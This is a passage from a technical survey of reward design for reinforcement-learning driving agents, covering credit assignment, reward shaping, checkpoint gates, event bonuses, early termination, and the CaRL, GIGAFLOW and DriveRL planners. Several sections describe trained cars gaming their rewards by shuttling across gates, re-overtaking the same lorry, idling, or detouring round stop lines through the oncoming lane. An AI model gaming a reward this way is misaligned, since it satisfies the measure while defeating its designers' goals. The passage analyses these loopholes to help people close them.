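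Training the network to predict the outcome is a second learning problem. It must learn from the outcomes of completed drives that braking for the pedestrian raised the chance of success by two percentage points, the same weak signal that took about 10,000 drives to detect with Monte Carlo returns. The network can do better by pooling similar situations, but this does not strengthen the signal. When its prediction changes for no good reason, the error also becomes a misleading reward. To limit this, RUDDER uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step and tends to keep its prediction steady until something relevant happens. Arjona-Medina and colleagues add that the extra training may not be worthwhile when rewards are not delayed, and that very long episodes are difficult for the network.

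On three artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives, including potential-based shaping, which was tested on only one of them. Across 52 Atari games, PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. The gains were largest in games with long delays. None of the tests involved driving, although the project page by ml-jku, the research group behind the method, gives autonomous driving as an example of a task that needs this kind of learning.

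Later methods keep the idea but divide the reward differently. *Latent Reward* (2024) describes a line of work that includes spreading the return evenly over all steps, which would give every decision, good or bad, 1/300 of the return on a successful 300-step drive. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) traces an outcome back through a chain of explanations and places the reward at the events in that chain, again without changing the total.

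### Driving rewards that look potential-based

Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely, none discusses a guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and only two acknowledge the shaping. Only three reported the return of their trained cars, so for the others it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from the reward.

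Calling a reward term "potential-based" also does not guarantee that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the label for a term that, at every step, gives the car a reward equal to its remaining distance along the road. This term is a potential rather than a difference between two potentials, so the rewards do not cancel. As printed, it is also largest when the car is furthest behind its target, so it would reward staying there unless the coordinates run backwards.

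*Hybrid Differential Reward* (2025), a study of cooperative driving, rewards changes in a potential, mainly to distinguish between actions. When a vehicle needs to move right, a reward for its current position is almost the same whichever way it steers in the next tenth of a second. Rewarding the change in potential gives a high reward for moving right, a moderate one for going straight and a low one for moving left.

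In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) explicitly aim to guarantee that earlier reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Their car has to complete a lap of a race track without touching the walls, and should also stay near the centre, keep within a speed range and steer smoothly. Each requirement has a score, which is multiplied by the scores of all the more important requirements, and the potential is the sum of these products. Smooth steering therefore adds nothing to the potential once the car has hit a wall. The task's own reward is 1 for completing the lap. They report faster learning than with competing methods and more comfortable driving, and they ran the trained policies on small F1TENTH race cars.

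Their formula is the difference between the two potentials, without the discount factor gamma, and they claim the guarantee only for undiscounted episodes. It does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends. The improvement in comfort suggests an effect that the guarantee does not cover, because the lap reward ignores comfort, and shaping that shifted every policy's return equally would leave a smooth lap and a jerky one tied. The smoother driving must come from the potential left over at the end, from any discounting during training, or from shaping that steers the learner towards one of many equally good policies.

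## What happens when reward is paid at fixed distances or at particular decisions?

Potential-based shaping gives the car feedback at every step. A designer can also reward the car at a few places along the road, or whenever it completes a useful maneuver such as an overtake. Aradi cites only one study of rewards at fixed distances, in which a car learned to keep its lane by driving through ten virtual gates.

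### Ten gates on a winding track

*Reinforcement learning-based motion planning methods* (Fehér, 2023) describes the 2018 study in detail. A program generated random tracks, 8 metres wide, and made them harder each time the car completed one. At every step the car received its distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. It then chose a steering angle of −7, 0 or 7, presumably in degrees.

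Ten gates stood at equal distances along the track, and driving through one earned

$$r_{\text{gate}} = \max\left(1 - \frac{|d_y|}{4} - \frac{|d_\psi|}{5},\; 0\right)$$

where $d_y$ is the distance from the lane centre in metres and $d_\psi$ is the heading error in degrees. A perfect crossing earns 1, so a perfect lap earns 10. A car that is one metre off centre and one degree askew earns 0.55, and a car that is two metres off and 2.5 degrees askew earns nothing. Between gates the car earned nothing, however well it drove.

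The episode ended with a penalty if the car left the track, pointed too far from the lane direction or missed a gate. The size of the penalty is uncertain because the list of settings gives a penalty constant of −1, but the description of the reward mentions 10. A penalty of 1 would cancel the reward for one perfect gate, and a penalty of 10 would cancel the reward for a whole perfect lap. The car controlled only its steering, so it could not avoid the penalty by stopping.

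The car was trained by Q-learning with a small neural network and a discount factor of 0.95. After 3,000 training episodes it completed ten laps on random tracks, though it steered less accurately than a classical controller would. Fehér reports that it reduced its error only at the gates and did not steer to stay centred all the way round.

The car cannot time its straightening to the gates, though it looks as if it learned to. Its two inputs do not include the distance to the next gate, and its network has no memory, so for the same position and heading it steers the same way whether the gate is one metre ahead or fifty. Its weaving may have matched the gate spacing by chance. The steering probably causes much of the weaving, because the car has only three fixed angles, which rarely match a bend, and has to alternate between them. Fehér did not train a car with the same reward formula applied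 at every step, which would have shown how much of the weaving came from the gates.

Leaving out the distance to the gate also makes learning noisier. If gates come every 30 steps and the car crosses each one perfectly, its discounted future reward at a gamma of 0.95 is about 1.27 just before a gate and 0.27 just after it. The network receives the same two numbers as input in both places, so it learns a value in between, and the difference acts as noise. A designer could remove this noise by adding the distance to the next gate to the network's input, but the car could then drive carelessly until just before each gate, as Fehér describes.

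### Ten measurements and one reward

A later project by the same group gives clearer evidence that checkpoint position affects behaviour. Fehér, Aradi and Bécsi (2020), in *Fast Prototype Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning–based Trajectory Planner*, trained an agent that plans a whole path in a single decision. The agent receives the car's current state and a target state about three seconds ahead, and chooses two points between them. A program draws a smooth curve through the points, and a simulated car drives along it. The agent then gets one reward, which combines wheel slip throughout the drive with position and heading errors at ten checkpoints.

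In an earlier version, the agent planned lopsided paths with a hard bend in the last quarter, which earned as much reward as paths that spread the turning evenly. Part of the error from a late bend appears only after the path ends, beyond the last checkpoint. In tests with an industrial vehicle simulator, the car accelerated sharply sideways at the end of the path and on the straight road beyond it.

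Fehér and colleagues responded by placing the checkpoints closer together towards the end. The new paths were much more symmetrical, and the accelerations were lower and more even. When ten checkpoints are evenly spaced, three fall in the last quarter (at 80%, 90% and 100% of the path). Moving two more there, for example, would raise that quarter's share of the measurements from 30% to 50%.

In both versions, this agent received its reward once, after the drive. The lopsided paths therefore came from where the simulator measured the errors, and giving the same total reward earlier would not have fixed them. At the lane-keeping gates, the simulator both measures the error and gives the reward. It could instead measure the error at every step and base the reward at the next gate on the average. The car would still receive ten rewards per lap, but careless driving between gates would reduce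 them.

### How far apart should the gates be?

On the 300-metre drive, ten gates stand 30 metres apart and each can pay a tenth of the total. The car moves one metre per step, so the next reward is never more than 30 steps away. The table shows how the number of gates, counting the goal as the last one, changes the learning problem. It uses a gamma of 0.99, and a lambda of 0.95 for the third column:

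| Gates | Next reward, seen from the start of a stretch | Credit to that first step while the value function is still zero | Chance that an untrained car reaches the first gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the goal) | 0.049 | 0.00000001 | 0.00002% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 60% |

The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, a 95% chance of getting through each step without a mistake that ends the drive. Such a car has almost no chance of reaching the goal by luck, but it reaches the first of ten gates about once in five attempts. For an untrained car, this matters far more than the discount, because the car now receives a reward regularly instead of almost never. Going from ten gates to thirty helps much less. With 300 gates, the car would have a per-step reward.

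The discount factor, gamma, has to suit the spacing between rewards. A reward keeps about half its value over 69 steps at a gamma of 0.99, but over only 13 steps at the 0.95 used in the lane-keeping study. If those gates were 30 steps apart, a gamma of 0.95 would reduce the next gate's reward to 21% of its value at the start of a stretch.

Wide spacing also reduces partial credit. A car that crashes after 95 metres keeps 0.3 of the total reward with ten gates and nothing with three. A reckless start earns less with few gates, and the reward comes closer to pass-or-fail. The ten segments in Osiński's experiment are a compromise of this kind, although the experiment included no other segment counts for comparison.

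Gates that measure only progress along the route leave the car free to choose its lane position at any spacing, but if they use Fehér's formula, spacing matters a great deal. A car that moves 1.5 metres sideways for a stretch of 15 metres to pass a parked van loses 0.375 of a gate's reward if that gate stands beside the van, and nothing if the van is between gates. A per-step version of the formula, scaled to the same total, would deduct half of that 0.375 for every van, wherever it stood.

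The car loses the same amount of reward on average, but with fixed gates it is a matter of luck whether it loses any for a sensible manoeuvre. A designer could move the gates at random in each episode and hide their positions from the car. The car would then have the same incentives on average as with a per-step reward, but fewer and noisier rewards to learn from. Gates at fixed, visible positions leave the car free to manoeuvre between them, and the designer should place them where lane position matters, such as at the exit of a bend.

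### Why each gate should pay only once

A gate that gives a reward on every crossing encourages repeated crossings. If each of the ten gates gives 0.1 and the car needs four seconds to back up and cross again, the car can collect any amount of reward this way without discounting. With a gamma of 0.99, shuttling across the last gate before the goal is worth about 0.20, while driving on to the goal, which ends the episode, is worth 0.07. The best policy is therefore to drive nine-tenths of the route and then shuttle across that gate until time runs out.

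Rewarding each gate only once stops a car from collecting reward by crossing the same gate repeatedly, but on a closed track the car can still earn reward by driving the wrong way. The last gate of a lap may be just behind the starting line, so a car can reach it in a second by reversing. The usual remedy is to number the gates and reward only the next one in the sequence. Alternatively, the simulator can subtract the reward when the car crosses a gate backwards, which makes the gates behave much like potential-based shaping.

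CarRacing, a practice task in the Gymnasium software library, uses a dense version of the same idea. It divides a winding track into a few hundred tiles. The car earns 1,000 divided by the number of tiles the first time it touches each tile, and loses 0.1 every frame. A car that covers the whole track in 732 frames scores 926.8. If it takes twice as long, it scores 853.6, only 8% less, so before discounting, covering the track matters much more than covering it quickly. With 300 tiles, a car that finishes in 732 frames earns a tile reward every two or three frames, which is close to a per-step reward.

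Agents for racing games often learn from the limiting case, a reward at every step for progress along the centre line of the track. This reward doesn't specify which line the car should take. On a bend whose centre line has a radius of 50 metres, a car driving two metres inside that line travels 4% less distance for the same progress, so at the same speed it receives its reward sooner. The lane-keeping gates would give this car half the reward of one on the centre line. Agents trained with the two designs would therefore take different lines through the bend, even if both designs gave rewards at the same moments.

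### Overtakes, lane changes and junctions

Event rewards depend on what the car does rather than how far it has gone. *Driving Beyond Privilege* includes them in the dense reward for its overtaking task. The car gets 200 the first time it passes the vehicle ahead, another 200 the first time it returns to its lane after passing, and loses 500 for a collision. The rest of the reward comes from per-step terms for progress, speed and lane discipline.

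The three event amounts make overtaking worthwhile even at a high risk of crashing. A completed overtake earns 400, a crash after passing leaves a total of −300, and staying behind earns 0. Ignoring discounting and the per-step terms, attempting the overtake is better than staying behind if the chance of such a crash is below 57%. If the crash comes before the car has passed, the limit is 44%. The per-step terms change these limits, but a designer who compared only 200 with 500 would probably have expected lower ones.

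The results do not show how much the event rewards contributed, because no car trained on the rest of the dense reward without them. On the practised routes, the car reached the goal in 95.3% of drives but completed the overtake in only 71.2%, even with 400 points on offer. On new routes, it got ahead of the other vehicle in 8.3% of drives and completed the overtake in 0.7%. Getting ahead, which earns a bonus, is the easier part of the manoeuvre.

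The word "first" in this reward matters because without it a car could earn more by overtaking the same vehicle repeatedly. Suppose a designer gives 1 for every overtake, on a ten-minute stretch of motorway with one slow lorry. A car that passes the lorry once earns 1. Another car passes it, slows down until the lorry has gone by, and passes it again. If this car moves between 20 metres behind the lorry and 20 metres ahead, at 5 metres per second faster or slower than the lorry, each cycle takes 16 seconds. It earns 37 over the ten minutes and on average travels no faster than the lorry. Each overtake may be perfectly executed, so watching just one would not reveal the problem.

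Rewarding the car only once for overtaking each vehicle removes the incentive to drop back and overtake it again. Subtracting 1 whenever another vehicle overtakes the car also removes this incentive, because being overtaken and then overtaking again adds up to zero before discounting. But the subtraction gives the car a reason to block faster traffic coming up from behind, which the once-per-vehicle reward does not.

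Rewards for different events can also cancel each other out. Aradi lists overtaking more vehicles and making few lane changes among the usual measures of performance, but an overtake normally takes two lane changes. If the bonus for overtaking is 1 and the penalty for each lane change is 0.6, every overtake gives a net reward of -0.2. The car will then stay behind a slower vehicle unless the time saved by overtaking adds more than 0.2 to the reward.

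A lane change is hard to judge at the moment the car makes it. Moving into a gap may look like a good decision at first but force the driver behind to brake two seconds later. The designer can delay the reward until two seconds after the manoeuvre and base it on whether anyone had to brake. At a gamma of 0.99, this delay of 20 steps reduces the reward by only 18%.

The timing of the reward also matters at junctions. If the car receives a bonus on entering a junction, it keeps the bonus even if it then crashes into crossing traffic. Giving the bonus only after the whole car has cleared the junction avoids this. The bonus should also apply only to junctions on the planned route, and only once for each, because otherwise the car could collect four bonuses per lap by driving round a city block.

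### When decisions last different lengths of time

A system that makes decisions such as "change lane" or "wait" may choose only once every few seconds, and some choices last longer than others. Aradi describes a highway-merging agent by Wolf and colleagues that accelerates, brakes or changes lane, and always completes the action it chooses. A lane change might take 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each, with rewards arriving throughout.

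The standard update discounts the next situation by a single gamma, which is wrong if 40 steps have passed. A *semi-Markov decision process* is a version of the theory in which decisions can last for different lengths of time. If a decision lasts $k$ steps, the learner first adds up the rewards received along the way:

$$R_k = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1}$$

It then updates the value of the situation in which the car made the decision:

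$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big(R_k + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)\big)$$

This resembles the n-step return, except that $k$ is the length of the car's decision rather than a setting of the algorithm. Researchers call such an extended action an *option*, defined by when the car may start it, how the car behaves during it and when it ends.

The intersection reward that Knox and colleagues examined, with its penalties of 0.01 per 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, shows the effect of getting the discount wrong. At its gamma of 0.99, a safe 20-step crossing, which pays 1 at the end, is worth 0.64 at the start. Now give the car the option of waiting for eight steps, after which, for simplicity, crossing is certain to be safe:

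| How the learner counts the wait | Value of waiting, then crossing | Crash risk below which crossing at once is better |
|---|---|---|
| Eight steps | 0.52 | 1.3% |
| One decision, with one penalty and one discount | 0.63 | 0.2% |

Counting the wait as one decision leaves almost no penalty for waiting. Here the mistake makes the car more cautious, which a designer might welcome. But it also makes the car prefer one eight-step wait to eight one-step waits, although both take 1.6 seconds. If a gap opens after the first step of the long wait, the car cannot use it for another 1.4 seconds.

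Longer decisions make credit assignment easier. If every decision lasts four steps, the 300-step drive contains 75 decisions, so value passes back through 75 decisions instead of 300. This may partly explain why the parking car of Tao and colleagues did so much better when it chose its actions four steps at a time. However, the car also reacts more slowly, which matters less in an empty car park than at a busy junction. A designer can reduce this delay by letting an option end early when something changes, for example by allowing the car to abandon a lane change if the gap closes. The learner then sets $k$ to the number of steps that actually passed.

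### Ending the episode before the accident

A designer can also penalise a failure before it happens. Under the rule that Aradi describes, an episode can end shortly before an accident, so the penalty arrives closer to the decision that caused it. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a lorry and the collision would follow 20 steps later. If the value function is still zero, gamma is 0.99 and lambda is 0.95, the decision to pull out receives 29% of the collision penalty. If a rule ends the episode five steps after the car pulls out and applies the same penalty, the decision receives 74%.

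Several of the systems above use rules of this kind. The lane-keeping car failed when its heading error grew too large, even if it was still on the track. The path planner in Fehér's thesis failed when wheel slip exceeded 0.1 or the heading error exceeded 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, an overtaking drive ends if the car leaves a band around its original lane. The band has to include the lane the car uses to overtake, or the rule would end every successful manoeuvre.

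A rule that ends the episode with the crash penalty when the car gets too close to an obstacle treats a possible accident as a certain one. Suppose the rule applies at a gap of one metre, and that without it the car would have recovered and arrived in 95 of 100 such cases. With a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, the situation is worth 0.9, ignoring the discount, but the rule teaches the car that it is worth −1. The car will then avoid narrow streets and dense merges where it would usually have succeeded. It also never practises recovering from a close call, because the episode always ends there, whereas a real drive would continue.

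Too small a penalty for ending an episode early causes the opposite error. If a crash carries a penalty of 10 and an early ending carries none, the car is not penalized for following too closely, because the episode ends before it can crash. If five in 100 such cases would have led to a crash, the average crash penalty would be 0.5, so an early-ending penalty of about 0.5 would reflect the risk. The designer would also have to account for the rewards the car would have earned in the other 95 cases. The right penalty changes during training, because the car recovers less often early in training than it does once it is skilled.

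The designer can switch the rule off in a small share of episodes and count how often a crash follows the point where it would have fired. Those episodes also let the car practise recovering. If such crashes become rare, the designer can move the threshold closer to the accident, or remove the rule once the car has learned enough from actual collisions.

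## Can payment for progress replace a sum of driving-style rewards?

A designer who doesn't want to choose gates or events can reward progress alone and end the drive when something goes wrong. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues did roughly this in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), an early study of reinforcement learning for driving. Jaeger and colleagues describe its reward as forward speed, with the episode ending at an infraction. The car only had to keep its lane on an empty street.

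Researchers who added other traffic reported that such a simple reward gave the car too little guidance. In 2020 Toromanoff and colleagues trained a car from scratch in CARLA traffic by rewarding closeness to a desired speed, position and heading. Roach and other leading CARLA agents were later trained with rewards of the same general design.

Sums of driving-style rewards are still in use. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) rewards a car in the CARLA simulator for making progress and reaching the goal, and penalises it for distance from a reference path, heading error, the wrong speed, the wrong lane, leaving the road and collisions. A car 1.5 metres or more from the path loses 22.5 at every 0.05-second step, so in just over a second it loses as much as the collision penalty of 500. The designer of such a sum has to balance every pair of terms in this way.

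### One step of CaRL's reward

Jaeger and colleagues returned to paying for progress, in traffic, with a planner called CaRL. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes in step $t$. Each $p_t$ is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a penalty that applies only when an infraction ends the episode.

In CARLA, six things end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and failing to move for 90 seconds. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. Lesser faults reduce the payment for progress:

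| Fault | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Being away from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being about to collide | 0.5 |
| Uncomfortable movement | Loses 1/12 for each of six limits exceeded |

On the 300-metre drive, one metre is a third of a percent of the route, so a faultless step earns 0.333. Suppose the car is 2 km/h over the limit, a quarter of the way from the lane centre to the marking, and braking too sharply for one of the comfort limits. It earns

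$$0.333 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.917 = 0.172$$

or about half the full payment.

The factor for being about to collide is stricter than it looks. The simulator projects every vehicle forward for one second at constant speed, and applies the factor if the car would overlap with another. In CARLA the factor then stays in force for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, which is longer than the whole drive. A car that has a close call after 100 metres therefore loses 33 of the 67 points still available, while one that crashes there loses all 67, plus 1 for $T$. This partly solves the problem of near misses.

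Because the factor lasts 50 seconds, without discounting the car would do best to stop after a close call, wait for the factor to expire, and then drive on for full reward. The rule against standing still would allow this. Jaeger and colleagues used a gamma of 0.99, which removes the incentive to wait because a delay of 500 steps shrinks all later reward to less than 1% of its value.

### A total of 100

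Jaeger and colleagues followed three principles. The total reward available should be finite, the reward should specify what to do but not how to do it, and the behaviour that maximises the reward should also maximise the benchmark's metric.

The most important feature of CaRL's reward here is its finite total. A route is worth 100 points however long the car takes, and a stationary car earns nothing, so waiting only delays the points. Roach's reward gives a stationary car points at every red light, so the car could benefit from waiting through a green light to collect more at the next red.

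The principle that a reward should specify what to achieve, not how to achieve it, rules out using a hand-written planner to calculate the "desired" speed or position. CaRL's reward uses no such planner and so doesn't inherit its mistakes, although the lane-centre factor still favours a particular way of driving.

A reward that matches the metric also shares its faults. A car that crashes halfway collects 50 points and loses 1, ending with 49, while a car that never sets off ends with 0. CaRL's reward thus ranks the crashed car higher and fails the second check by Knox and colleagues, as do most of the published rewards they examined. CARLA's driving score ranks the two cars the same way. Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that an unskilled car would not lose points by starting to drive.

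Discounting can also make a reward for progress favour risky driving. Suppose the car reaches a junction with all 300 metres still to go. With a gamma of 0.99, the return for the remaining route is 31.7 if the car goes at once and 25.9 if it first waits two seconds. Since a crash returns −1, going at once has the higher expected return whenever the crash risk is below about 18%. The factor for close calls corrects much of this. If the gap is tight enough to trigger it, going at once returns only 15.8 even when the car is certain to get through. The factor relies on a one-second forecast of the other cars' movements, so a sensible choice at the junction depends on that forecast as well as on the reward for progress.

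### The effect of larger batches

PPO collects driving experience, divides it into mini-batches, and updates the policy once per mini-batch. A larger mini-batch averages over more steps, so each update is less noisy. Larger mini-batches also let many simulators and processors share the work, which makes long training runs practical.

Jaeger and colleagues trained cars with Roach's reward and with their own, at two mini-batch sizes. They tested on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 dangerous situations. The table gives driving scores, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

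| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

In the experiment, the simple reward did worse than Roach's at the usual size of 256, as the older reports found, but much better at 1,024. Cars trained on Roach's reward stayed still on many routes, and by the end of training had begun to accelerate but not to steer.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches had been helping, because random errors in the updates can push a policy out of a local optimum, such as standing still under Roach's reward. A mini-batch four times as large halves those errors, so the policy is more likely to stay there. CaRL's reward avoids this local optimum because a stationary car receives no reward.

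They offer this as a hypothesis, but the experiment allows another explanation. They enlarged the mini-batches by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, the policy received only a quarter as many updates. A car that has learned to accelerate but not yet to steer may have needed more of them. The simple reward improved under the same conditions, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation, but a longer run with Roach's reward would have helped distinguish the two hypotheses.

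The table also shows that the new reward's direct benefit was small. When each reward is used with its better mini-batch size, CaRL's leads by 4 points, or about 1.2 standard errors. Its main advantage is that it allows much larger training runs.

### From 10 million to 300 million steps

CaRL's final version trained for 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs. Its driving score was 64 ± 2, compared with 31 ± 7 for the same design after 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024. Because the number of steps and the mini-batch size increased together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

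The starting point of 31 is lower than the 38 in the batch experiment because Jaeger and colleagues had extended the car's view ahead from 30 to 78 metres and shown the planned route only inside junctions, so the car had to choose its own lane. Collisions with vehicles fell, but the car took more wrong turns, and the share of the route it completed dropped from 94% to 63%. With 300 million training steps, route completion recovered to 82%.

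On the same routes, the planners compared as follows:

| Planner | How it was made | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 7 | 39% |

The 42-point lead over Roach overstates the reward's effect. Roach's score comes from training with its original settings for 10 million steps. With better settings and the same reward, it rises to 34. Jaeger and colleagues had to reconstruct Think2Drive from its paper, which omits several settings, so Think2Drive's score may be too low.

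PDM-Lite wins partly because, unlike the others, it receives information from the simulator about which dangerous situation is coming, and it has special rules for some of them. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h to CaRL's 16.4.

CaRL's most common failures are missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that run red lights. All five planners receive exact positions from the simulator instead of camera images. CaRL also trained in the towns where it was tested, so the scores give little evidence of how well it would drive in unfamiliar ones.

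Jaeger and colleagues tested only PPO, which they chose because it learns from sums of actual rewards. They expect that Q-learning, which passes value back one step at a time, might have more trouble with a reward that gives so little local guidance. No one has yet reported testing Q-learning with CaRL's reward.

### A survival bonus for short scenes

Scenes in nuPlan always last 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route sooner. Once the route is complete, the car can earn no more reward from progress alone, so it loses no reward by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that cars trained this way drove aggressively for short-term progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

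They therefore gave 60% of the reward for surviving and 40% for the original formula:

$$r_t^* = 0.4\,r_t + \frac{0.6 \times 100}{150}$$

The scene has 150 steps, so the survival bonus is 0.4 per step, and the total reward still can't exceed 100. The bonus changes the ranking of bad outcomes, because a car that stands still throughout now receives 60, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene receives 49.6.

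After 500 million training steps, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 test when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best purely imitation-based planner in the comparison scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored 92.8 and 92.1.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained another version for nuPlan that added terms for close calls, speeding and comfort to progress, in the proportions that nuPlan's own score uses, instead of multiplying progress by them as in their original design. With twice as much training, this version did better than the earlier one, scoring 93.9 and 93.1, and beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the longer training.

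In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same sum of rewards made driving worse because cars got stuck standing still. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene already moving at the recorded human driver's speed, so it can't learn to never set off. This suggests that a sum of rewards is most harmful when the car can earn much of it without driving.

### Style as a discount on progress

CaRL and Roach both reward the car at every step, but CaRL's reward specifies much less of how the car should drive. Per-step rewards therefore do not have to make the car follow a designer's idea of good driving.

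CaRL's reward still constrains driving style to some extent. When Jaeger and colleagues left out the factor for the lane centre, the car still learned to drive, but it treated the road as one open surface and its driving looked unnatural. They also had to measure comfort, though the limits they set for CARLA are very wide, allowing the car to brake at up to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. They acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real vehicle.

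Because the style terms multiply the reward for progress, a car can't gain anything by being well centred and can only lose part of that reward by being badly centred. The loss depends on the distance driven off-centre, not the time spent there. For example, a car that drives 15 metres halfway between the lane centre and the marking to pass a cyclist loses 2.5 of the route's 100 points, whether it passes at 10 metres per second or at 2. Under a fixed penalty per step, the slower pass would lose five times as many points as the faster one, which would encourage faster passing.

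*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward with no style terms, covering only the goal, collisions and leaving the road. In reactive nuPlan traffic, the car made good progress and scored 67 out of 100 overall, but it scored 39 for comfort, compared with 89 for CaRL with its progress reward. The two cars were also trained differently, but the result fits the expectation that a car will not drive smoothly if smoothness never affects its reward.

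### Many terms with random weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents GIGAFLOW, which keeps many reward terms and draws their weights at random for each simulated driver. The policy receives the weights as input, so one network learns a range of driving styles. In self-play, copies of that network control all the traffic, so each car meets both careful and reckless drivers. The designer chooses a single set of weights only after training, for the car the policy will drive.

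Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system and published its formulas. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint, and a collision costs

$$C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second and $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with a $C$ of 1 loses 2, or eight waypoints. A driver with a $C$ of 0.1 loses 0.2, which is less than one waypoint, and can carry on driving afterwards. The weights had the intended effect. Drivers with a $C$ below 0.1 should appear in about 19% of pairs of vehicles, but they were involved in 49% of collisions.

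Random weights can't fix a reward term that measures the wrong thing. In this system the simulator penalises a car for crossing its own lane's stop line on red, so some cars drove round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. A larger penalty would only have increased the incentive to take this detour. CaRL ends the episode when a car enters the junction on red, even if the car has driven round the stop line.

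GIGAFLOW's policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents among copies of itself. It scored 92 on the original Longest6 routes in CARLA, where the best car by Sisask and colleagues scored 23, but their networks were about a tenth of the size, were trained on one processor, and had not been trained on CARLA's maps. GIGAFLOW's 92 is also not comparable with CaRL's 64, which comes from longest6 v2, where traffic moves two to three times as fast.

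GIGAFLOW trained on about a trillion samples, equal to 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and scored 93.8 in reactive nuPlan traffic. Jaeger and colleagues came within a point of that with a billion samples, but they used the version of CaRL that sums its rewards, so the comparison is not evidence for the progress reward. GIGAFLOW counts a separate sample for every vehicle in the scene, and its simulator is so fast that the two methods needed similar amounts of computing despite the gap in sample counts.

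Distelzweig and colleagues point out that even with random weights, somebody still has to choose the range from which to draw them. But self-play without such variety generalized poorly in their experiments, which trained cars for 100 billion steps on either a simple reward or a more complex one with style terms. With the simple reward, the car almost never caused a collision among its own copies, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model. More training did not close the gap, and the complex reward widened it. Simplifying the reward therefore does not protect a car against overfitting to the traffic it trained with.

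Later projects address other limits. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained entirely on synthetic maps. *SHRED* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all moved according to the same vehicle model. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift from human habits, which makes it hard for them to coordinate safely with people.

### Scores since CaRL

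The highest Val14 scores now belong to DriveRL, the driving policy in *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi:

| Planner | Reward | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Progress times factors, plus survival | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | Sum of progress and style terms | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | Many terms with random weights | Not reported | 93.8 |
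| DriveRL | Goal bonus plus a product of six quality scores | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| DriveRL with search while driving | As above | 95.5 | 94.5 |

DriveRL keeps the multiplication in CaRL's reward but drops the reward for progress. Each step gives up to 1/110, multiplied by six scores for such things as lane position, comfort and time to collision, so good scores on some can't offset a bad score on another. Coming within 1.5 metres of the goal adds 0.5 once. A collision subtracts 1, and leaving the road subtracts 2 or more, depending on speed.

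A car that stands still safely for all 110 steps could earn a total reward of up to 1 without reaching the goal. The same car would earn nothing under CaRL's reward in CARLA. DriveRL evidently learned to drive anyway, perhaps because its training scenes, like CaRL's in nuPlan, begin from recorded driving. It trained on about 52 billion steps, a hundred times as many as CaRL used with the progress reward. Its higher score is therefore weak evidence about which reward is better.

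*DriveZero* reports that DriveRL beats a replay of the recorded human drives, which scores 93.5 in recorded traffic. Jaeger and colleagues had shown that much of the replay's shortfall comes from the controller that steers the simulated car along the recorded path. With a more accurate controller, the human drives score 96.2, which is higher than DriveRL's score.

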